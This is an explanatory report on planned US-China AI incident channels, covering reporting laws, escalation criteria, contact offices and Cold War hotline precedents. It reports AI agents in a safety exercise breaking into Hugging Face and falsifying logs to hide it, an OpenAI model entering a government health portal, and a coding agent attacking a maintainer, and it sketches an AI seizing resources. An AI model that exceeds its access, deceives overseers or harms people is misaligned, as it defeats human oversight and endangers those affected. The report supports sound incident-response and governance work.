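# International AI crisis communication channels: two-party or many-party membership

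## What is an AI crisis channel, and what has been agreed?

An AI crisis communication channel is an agreed way for governments to warn one another about dangerous events involving artificial intelligence (AI) and answer each other's questions about them. In September 2026 the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI systems, agreed to create one. Each government's summary of the agreement describes the channel in a single sentence. Neither government has said publicly which events the channel will cover, who will answer the messages, or whether other countries could join.

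Governments have two kinds of situation in mind. In one, an AI system in one country does something that another country could mistake for an attack. Many AI systems now work as agents, programs that carry out tasks on the internet with little supervision, and some have broken into computers that their makers never meant them to reach. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, describes two cases. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A breach like this could look much worse between rivals. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times's *What to expect from US-China AI safety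 talks*, wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing also worries that the major powers mistrust each other so deeply that one of them could easily read an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation.

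In the other kind of situation, nobody suspects an attack, but an incident is spreading and several governments have to act. Thieves might copy a powerful model and sell it, or an agent might plant malicious code in software that hospitals in a dozen countries use. The warning has to reach whoever can stop the damage, which may be a government with no AI industry of its own. Much of the argument over membership comes from this difference, because two rivals can clear up a misreading between themselves, but a warning about a spreading incident may have to reach many governments.

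In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. An AI crisis is an incident, or a state's interpretation of one, that could lead to large-scale harm or conflict unless governments act quickly. The definition includes a state's interpretation because a breach in which nothing is stolen or damaged can still become a crisis if the victim takes it for the start of an attack.

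### Four things people call a hotline

News reports often call the US-China arrangement a hotline. Strictly, a hotline is a dedicated, always-available line between named offices or leaders of two or more states, like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. People also use the word more loosely for at least four arrangements with different purposes.

A leaders' line connects heads of state or their immediate staffs. It is useful because a president can order a military response to stop or promise that none is coming. But presidents know little about what an AI agent did on a server, so the line suits technical problems that have become political ones. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command-and-control systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

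A notification channel connects offices at a lower level. A state uses it to send notifications, which tell another state, without accepting blame, that an incident has happened or may happen. The channel needs a trigger, the agreed condition under which a state should send a notification. Each state also needs a point of contact, the named office that must send, receive and answer messages on its behalf.

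A standing dialogue is a series of scheduled meetings in which officials compare views on risks and settle definitions. They could also use the meetings to write the rules of a notification channel. But a dialogue is too slow for urgent questions, because the next meeting may be months away.

A directory of contacts, the most modest of the four, is a list of offices, telephone numbers and addresses in which each state keeps its own entry up to date. A directory does not by itself oblige anyone to report anything. Members can check that it works with a ping test, a routine message sent to see whether and how quickly a point of contact answers.

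An incident channel is any agreed route for sending and answering warnings about incidents, whatever technology it uses. The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel in this broad sense, as well as a standing dialogue. American officials' descriptions suggest that the channel is for notification between offices, but the published texts do not rule out a line between leaders.

Any of these can be bilateral, with two members; small-group, with a few chosen members; or multilateral, with membership open to many or all states. A third state is one outside the channel that may be harmed by an incident or be the source of one, as Australia would be for a US-China channel. Some agreements contain an accession clause, which determines which other states may join and on what terms.

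### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The idea of an AI channel between Washington and Beijing goes back to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, and the two leaders authorised talks.

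Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and they went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Chinese writers Sun and Zhang called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive in *Keeping the genie bottled* (2024). Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, judged the outcomes modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

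Explanations differ on why the talks failed, which matters for the present attempt. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see a trap in any American proposal to restrict a capability. Ryan Hass, a former US official, put more of the blame on preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and said that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point to the make-up of the delegations and want future ones to pair senior officials with technical experts. The two sides' purposes also differed, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an analysis of Chinese technology policy. The National Security Council and the State Department,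 which led for the United States, treated the talks as risk management, while China seemed to see them mainly as another way to steady the whole relationship.

In August 2024, Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing. The Chinese press release pointed to a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' translation in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). No second round took place under Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) counted more than two years without official talks on AI.

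The Biden years produced one substantive statement. In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but that is broader than what they affirmed, since a state could use AI to sort radar warnings and still leave the decision to launch with a person. The statement created no means of communication. Sullivan said he urged the incoming Trump administration to take up the dialogue and found little interest.

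That changed in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. On the eve of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior US official told reporters that the two countries should set up a channel of communication on AI, but that its form and formality were "yet to be determined". According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed at their summit on a dialogue between their governments. He did not mention a channel for incidents.

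Before the dialogue first met in September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead for the United States. China's commerce ministry afterwards placed the meeting under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. So on the American side, economic officials had replaced the security officials and diplomats who went to Geneva. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times noted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how it would work.

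Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and both governments announced the channel at the end of it. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

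Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that they would "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details, as KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

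None of these statements reports that the channel has opened. Both governments had scheduled another exchange in the dialogue for November, but neither appears to have announced one apart from the leaders' own conversation. As of early December 2026, the two governments have committed to the channel but, as far as outsiders can tell, it is not yet in operation. The presidents next plan to meet at the Group of 20 (G20) summit of large economies in Miami in December. Chip restrictions are still likely to cause trouble, as they did in Geneva. The US Commerce Department tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting and Beijing objected, but this time the leaders still met and talked about AI.

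### The two texts

The American text is a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which the White House published late on 25 September, Washington time. The Chinese text is a list of eight outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which the state news agency, Xinhua, published the next day. The passages on AI are short. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

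| | White House, in The Korea Times | China, in Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
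| Status of the channel | "agreed to establish" | "agree to establish" |

The passages match so closely, down to the phrase about exchanging views on "risks and benefits", that officials very probably agreed on the wording together. That makes the shared points more reliable than either government's word alone. Both governments accept that there will be a bilateral channel for incidents, and both describe it as still to come.

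The visible disagreement between the US and China is over what to call AI. The Trump administration has officially called all AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) since September 2026, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline*, but kept writing "AI". The difference could matter because superintelligence elsewhere usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. A rule about "SI incidents" would therefore need a definition to make clear that it also covers an ordinary AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network.

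### What the governments have not made public

The largest gap in what has been agreed is which incidents should trigger use of the channel. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security and in November, in the press report's paraphrase, of serious ones, while the two official texts use "incidents" without qualification. These thresholds differ, since a breach of a health data portal would count as an incident on almost any reading, but a government could reasonably deny that it threatened national security. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked in comments carried by The Straits Times whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. Specialists who spoke to VOA also expected different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet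 resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel could carry a steady flow of messages under Triolo's trigger, but perhaps a few a year under Chan's.

Neither government has named a point of contact. The Treasury and China's trade negotiators have run the talks, but they would not necessarily answer a warning at night, and Triolo expects the job to need dedicated technical staff. The governments have also published nothing on response times or on whether the receiving side must reply at all. There is some reason to ask, because US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times.

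It is unclear whether the AI channel covers military incidents, because there is also a separate military track. Xinhua reported separately that the two armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The Chinese statement gave few details, ABC News observed in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a military drone running on AI strayed across a boundary, officials might use the military line, the AI channel or both, and no published guidance specifies which. This omission is serious because many of the incidents that could start a conflict involve both AI and the military.

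Despite these gaps, specialists in several countries think the channel is worth having. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore described it to The Straits Times as a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of states misreading each other without limiting their weapons or technology, but he doubted whether the two sides would use it effectively. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in the same article that the two sides need only admit that they share vulnerabilities and don't have to trust each other first. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, was more guarded. VOA reported him as saying that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear.

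### Other states

Neither government has published an accession clause or any arrangement for passing warnings to third states. Both texts contain the word "bilateral", but this need not mean that the two governments considered and rejected wider membership. Trump does not object to larger formats on principle, at least for nuclear weapons. The same fact sheet, reprinted by Tulsa Today in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), records that he argued for arms control negotiations among the United States, Russia and China. Beijing presents the dialogue with Washington as one part of global AI governance. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman called it an "important pathway" and said in the same answer that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

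No other pair or group of states is publicly known to have an incident channel specifically for AI, though allied governments could have set one up quietly. In July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In September, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, issued a joint statement on emerging technologies. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, treats the two as competing offers to the rest of the world. Neither the organization nor the statement is known to include a route for urgent warnings. For now, if a government other than those of the United States and China wants to know whether an American or Chinese AI system is causing trouble on its networks, it must rely on its ordinary diplomatic and security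 contacts or ask the company.

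## How does a warning get from an AI company to another government?

Suppose an agent run by an American AI company slips malicious code into a free software package, and hospitals in several countries, including China, install it. For a warning to reach Beijing, the company first has to notice what its agent did and tell the US government. If American officials decide the incident is serious enough to pass on, they notify China's point of contact, whose staff acknowledge the message. Technicians on both sides then work out how to stop the damage, and the two governments later review how the exchange went.

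A hotline speeds up only the sending and acknowledgement of a warning. The earlier steps take place inside one country, under its own rules, and are likely to cause most of the delay.

### From the company to its own government

The developer is usually the first to know, because it can see its agents' logs. Even logs can mislead, as they did when the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified theirs. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), developers see most hazards early but have the least reason to report them, while the authorities who could measure the harm cannot see the event that caused it. Some incidents leave no trace with any developer. For example, intelligence services, journalists and media auditors discovered that Russian military intelligence was running influence campaigns with AI-written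 news articles. In other cases the victim notices first, so the first message across the border is a question about whose agent is involved. A channel needs a procedure for handling that question as well.

The breach of Australia's health data portal shows how long this stage can take. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of the portal in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had no evidence the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Whether OpenAI noticed the breach late or reported it late, there would have been no warning to send over a hotline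 to Canberra in the meantime.

Once a company knows about an incident, the law may limit how long it can wait. The main deadlines for developers of the most capable models are these:

| Rule | Who receives the report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
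| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | New York State | 72 hours |
| European Union (EU) code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

Californian law gives the company in the example up to 15 days to report. If it took all 15, Beijing would hear more than 15 days after the discovery, even if the hotline then delivered the message in ten minutes. The 24-hour rule would apply if the company understood that patients were in danger, but it may not know which hospitals have installed the package. The report would go to a state office in California, which may forward it to the federal government but does not have to.

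A law's definition of an incident can delay a warning more than its reporting deadline does. Gomez and colleagues explain that under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. An American company that has signed the EU code would therefore have to tell the EU within five days about a theft that it need not report in California. The EU would then know first, although it is not on the US-China channel.

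Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Congress had not defined an AI incident or how companies should report one, and that the state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The White House framework for overseeing the most powerful models, which companies were shown in August, contained no process for reporting incidents publicly. Officials may still hear about incidents privately, but that depends on a company's willingness to tell them.

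Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a much faster rule. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically minded user with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. As written, the rule covers only models already released to the public, so it probably would not have covered the Australian breach. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for models used internally too.

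China's reporting system is also immature, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh (2026). Their think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has published two of the more detailed proposals for the channel. However, China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so Chinese officials at least have a category for them.

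Specialists disagree about timing. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and only then a threshold for telling each other. Elmgren and Koh would start on the channel now, because building it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. Their case is stronger, since the two governments can work on the channel and the reporting systems at the same time. But until companies have to report, a government can pass on only what it happens to know, mostly incidents that are already public or have hit its own networks.

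### Deciding whether to warn

Officials who receive a company's report must judge it against the trigger. If they set the trigger too low, the other side's staff will learn to ignore the messages; if they set it too high, the warning comes after the damage. Gomez and colleagues have worked out a general method for deciding which AI incidents need international attention. Each case ends in one of three results. Assessors can escalate it, which means mobilising an international response, issue an alert, which means sharing information or offering support, or discard it. They apply eight criteria in order:

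1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? Assessors record whether their confidence is high, medium or low, and discard the case if AI clearly played no part.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military or national security systems. The researchers propose no exclusions.
3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation? There are three: an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.
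4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? If it shares a cause with another recent incident, assessors add up the harm from both. "Recent" means about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar way of using AI and 90 for a similar behaviour in different models.
5. Has it done serious harm? Assessors escalate if any type of harm reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
6. Is it spreading across borders? They escalate if harm has occurred in at least two jurisdictions, or if the incident is still spreading abroad and either needs action there to contain it or is doing irreversible harm. If it is spreading abroad but meets neither condition, they issue an alert.
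7. Has a contained incident done permanent damage with consequences for other countries? If so, they escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share? If so, they issue an alert. Otherwise they discard the case.

The third criterion exists because waiting for proof of harm can use up the only time anyone has to act. A developer whose model weights are stolen cannot see what the thieves later do with them. Similarly, international disease rules require governments to always report a few diseases.

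Judging whether harm is permanent is harder. The method uses a number, *D*, for the share of the change caused by an incident that nobody can undo, from 0 (everything is recoverable) to 1 (nothing is). Assessors estimate *D* separately at four levels: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology, and restoring the wider society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 at that level and at both later ones. In the hospital example, withdrawing the package might stop the process completely, giving a *D* close to 0 at the first level, but patient records without backups would stay lost. Since officials will rarely know the true figure in the first hours, they use the worst value consistent with the first reports. This favours warning early and correcting later, which seems right for an incident that may still be growing.

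The researchers tried the method on ten real or alleged incidents. Five led to escalation:

- a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude
- sexualised deepfakes, some of them of minors, which users of the chatbot Grok made at a rate of about 6,700 images an hour at the peak
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- a cluster of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence
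- a Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites that fed propaganda into the training data of AI models

Two of the five incidents produced an alert. In one, researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The researchers assessing the incidents discarded the other three. They could not confirm that AI had played a part in an alleged ricin plot in India. They considered AI a missed chance to raise the alarm about a school shooting, rather than a cause of it. They excluded the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets as a military matter. This exclusion seems inconsistent with their second criterion, which excludes no domain, although they also say that defence channels would handle such incidents in practice.

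The exercise shows that the criteria can sort messy cases, but it does not show that officials would sort them the same way in an emergency. The researchers chose and judged the incidents themselves, and they accept that other assessors might decide differently. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado point out that some legal thresholds, such as whether an AI system has breached EU law on fundamental rights, are almost impossible to test under pressure. They recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand and rehearsing their use on real incidents.

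A US-China channel would also need a narrower trigger than this. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow-building problems and would handle clearly hostile acts by states through other channels. Few, if any, of the five escalated cases meet that standard. Three were state-linked operations, including one connected to China, the psychological harm had no single triggering event, and it is doubtful that the deepfakes qualify.

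None of the ten cases involved an agent breaking into a company's systems during a test, the kind of incident the two governments now seem to have in mind. If assessors applied the criteria to the Hugging Face break-in, they would probably escalate at once if OpenAI could not confirm that it was able to stop its agents. If OpenAI could confirm this and the damage was limited, they would more likely issue an alert about a near miss.

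Even with a clear trigger, officials may hesitate to send a warning, because it can embarrass a leading company and show a rival what its models can do. Elmgren and Koh would nevertheless keep the channel voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. A binding duty would be harder to agree on and would invite accusations of cheating after every late message. With a voluntary channel, however, a government that receives no warning cannot tell whether nothing has happened or an incident has gone unreported.

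### What the message contains

Drafting a notification means trading off speed against detail. A sensible compromise is to send a short first notice while much is still unknown and promise a time for the next one. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to factual, technical information and leave out intelligence and arguments over who was responsible. They suggest building a shared template from existing schemes for classifying incidents, such as the Common Reporting Framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Fields for the confidence levels and types of spread in Gomez and colleagues' criteria would also be useful in the template.

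Here is an invented first notice for the hospital example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and status | 2027-014, first notice. Real event, not a test |
| Sent | 3 March 2027, 02:40 UTC, by the US point of contact |
| What happened | An AI coding agent added malicious code to a free software package that hospital record systems use |
| Role of AI | The agent caused the incident. Confidence: high |
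| Intent | Not a US government operation. The developer did not tell the agent to do this |
| Control | The developer has stopped the agent. Copies of the package remain online |
| Spread | Through the software supply chain. Downloads in at least nine countries, including China |
| Harm so far | Two hospitals cannot open patient records. No known injuries |
| Permanent damage | Possible loss of records without backups |
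| Request | Block the attached versions of the package and tell us of any affected hospitals |
| Sharing | You may pass this notice to other governments |
| Next update | By 06:40 UTC, or sooner if anyone is hurt |

The entry on intent does the most to prevent a misreading. China could not check it immediately, but if it were false, the United States would lose its credibility the next time. The entry on sharing matters to the other seven countries because, without it, Chinese officials would not know whether they could warn Brazil's health ministry or whether Washington had already done so.

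### Which office sends and answers

The point of contact needs technical staff who can understand a message and enough authority to get other officials to respond at any hour, but few offices have both. Asia Society, a New York-based policy and cultural organisation, calls this an "expertise-authority gap" in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* and finds it in both governments.

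Elmgren and Koh propose pairing each country's foreign ministry with a government body that specializes in AI. In the United States, the State Department would lead, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing advanced models. The State Department already runs the US end of a nuclear notification system through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a State Department official as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI centre could copy this structure, with a deputy from CAISI. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the Cyberspace Administration lead, so that messages would reach technical experts immediately.

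This is a reasonable division of labour, but CAISI may be an unreliable partner. It cannot block a model's release, and its testing agreements with companies are voluntary. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out its new head in April 2026, four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The alternatives also have problems. The National Security Agency has the expertise, but a rival government would find it awkward to work with a spy agency. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has tested models in classified settings since 2024 and would be hard to leave out of an incident involving weapons, but it has little to do with hospital software. The Treasury, which has led the talks so far, has influence with the president but only a small AI staff.

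Elmgren and Koh want civilian offices because they think political disputes disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones. For example, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, meetings under the US and Chinese militaries' maritime safety agreement stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024. The two countries agreed to reopen their military hotline in November 2023, but contact through it was limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

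But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Beijing also left calls unanswered on the leaders' hotline, which is not a military line. Military contacts are also active now. A new working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and the maritime talks took place in Shanghai later that month, in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported. There is also a practical reason to involve the armed forces, because if Chinese commanders find an American AI agent inside a military network, they are the people who most need to know that it is not an attack. A civilian office could still run the channel, with a standing duty to pass certain notices to defence officials within minutes.

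### A new line or new rules for an old one

The United States and China may not need new equipment. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggested either a dedicated AI line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. The two publicly known lines are the leaders' hotline of 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link of 2008, which connects the armed forces.

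Ruhl models the rules on the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents and certain planned missile launches. The AI version could cover accidents and require advance notice of major training runs or of new military systems that use AI. Advance notice would be much harder to agree on than accident reporting, because announcing a training run shows a rival what a company is about to build. Elmgren and Koh leave such commitments out of their narrower proposal.

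Adding rules to an existing line is cheap and quick, but it works less well for the hospital example. Elmgren and Koh note that the Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and that neither existing line has staff who can judge a technical report. The governments could shorten the notice period, but they would still have to find the staff. This is a reason to create a new route for technical notifications, with an agreed way to refer a case to the leaders' hotline if it becomes political.

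One of Ruhl's scenarios shows a limit of any two-party arrangement. In it, China learns that an advanced AI system in a third state is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure, and it calls Washington. The two powers can talk within minutes, but their channel does not include the government that could order the laboratory to shut the system down.

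In his other scenario, which is military, an American drone malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and US commanders want to tell the Chinese armed forces that its behaviour is unintended. For cases like this, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a former US advisory body, suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later developed the idea further. Such an agreement could set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces and give officers a regular way to discuss encounters that go wrong. It would complement an incident channel, which would still be needed for non-military cases such as an AI agent running out of control in a hospital network.

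### After the message arrives

The receiving office should acknowledge a notification at once, even if it knows nothing about the incident. The acknowledgement need only confirm that a named person has read the message. It should not imply that the receiving government accepts the account, because officials would then delay it while they investigated. Without an agreed rule on replies, an hour's silence from Beijing could mean that the duty officer is asleep, that the message is waiting for political approval, or that the government does not believe it.

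Regular use of the channel makes silence less likely. Elmgren and Koh want it to carry frequent non-emergency messages so that it keeps working, and they want both governments to recognize it formally, with provisions for renewal. Routine messages can also show that a contact has moved office or that a template is confusing before an emergency occurs.

The two governments' interests clash most over technical follow-up. To clean up the hospital systems, Chinese engineers need to know how the agent's code works. But if the code exploits a flaw that nobody has fixed, the explanation could also help Chinese intelligence attack American hospitals. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A workable rule might be to send file names and signs of infection at once and hold back the details of the flaw until a repair is available.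 But this slows the engineers down, and a government under attack may suspect that the other is hiding something.

The last step is a review, for which IAPS has a separate proposal. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, 2026), published shortly before the September talks, recommends a standing body with four functions. It would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information about risks and domestic rules, set up the notification procedures, and consult after incidents to review them. A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, which the two sides would introduce in phases. Members would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian bodies. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

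This dialogue would supply much of what the notification channel lacks. Its members could agree on what counts as an incident before one occurs, and company engineers could explain afterward what happened. Elmgren and Koh expect the notification channel to sit within or alongside such a dialogue if it becomes permanent. Placing it alongside is safer, because a government that suspends the dialogue in protest could also cut off the warnings if the same officials run the review meetings and the night desk that receives warnings. Godek and Elmgren take the maritime safety agreement as their model because its meetings are regular and its scope is narrow, but those meetings stopped for about 20 months after Pelosi's visit.

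## Have hotlines between two rivals worked?

Hotlines between two rivals have a mixed record. Governments have used them to explain accidents and alarming military movements before the other side drew the wrong conclusion. They have also sent threats over them, and in several crises one side did not answer. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the line between Washington and Moscow, because the United States has published some of the messages.

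### The Washington-Moscow line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between US President John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive through ordinary diplomatic routes. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which reflected Moscow's intentions. On 12 December the United States proposed a direct link, as Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June, and the line began working on 30 August. Although the United States had made its proposal to an 18-nation disarmament committee, the line connected only the two governments. It carried typed messages because officials feared that live interpretation would cause mistakes and heated exchanges.

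The leaders sent nothing of substance over the hotline for almost four years. On 5 June 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The United States supported Israel and the Soviet Union supported the Arab states, so each had reason to fear that its friends would drag it into a fight with the other. A message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 that morning. By the war's end on 10 June, he and President Lyndon Johnson had exchanged 20 messages, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

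At the start of the exchange, American operators asked their colleagues in Moscow how to address Kosygin, and Johnson's first message went out to "Comrade Kosygin". The Russians wondered whether the president was mocking them. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was in the White House during the crisis, recounted this in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also described a more serious confusion on 6 June. Johnson suggested that both countries support a United Nations (UN) resolution calling for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of troops, which would have suited the Soviet Union's Arab allies. The line was fast, but Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. Meanwhile, the Soviet government had not coordinated with its envoy in New York, who agreed to a ceasefire without a withdrawal.

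Two days later, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft to the scene. Soviet ships had been shadowing the American carriers since 2 June, according to an official note to *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, so Soviet commanders could have taken the flights for an American entry into the war. Johnson used the line as its designers had hoped, telling Kosygin what had happened and why the aircraft were flying. Thompson considered this a very successful use of the line and thought it had made a big impression on the Russians.

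The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria. Kosygin wrote that if Israel did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", "including military", and that a clash between the two powers could lead to "grave catastrophe". Little of the delay in replying was technical. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* records that the message reached Washington in four minutes and that Johnson had it in English 17 minutes after Moscow sent it. He took another 25 minutes to approve a reply.

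In a calm reply over the hotline, Johnson said that he had pressed Israel to stop and that the Israelis believed the firing had ended. But he also ordered the US Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean as a warning. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director Richard Helms expected Soviet submarines to report the turn to Moscow immediately.

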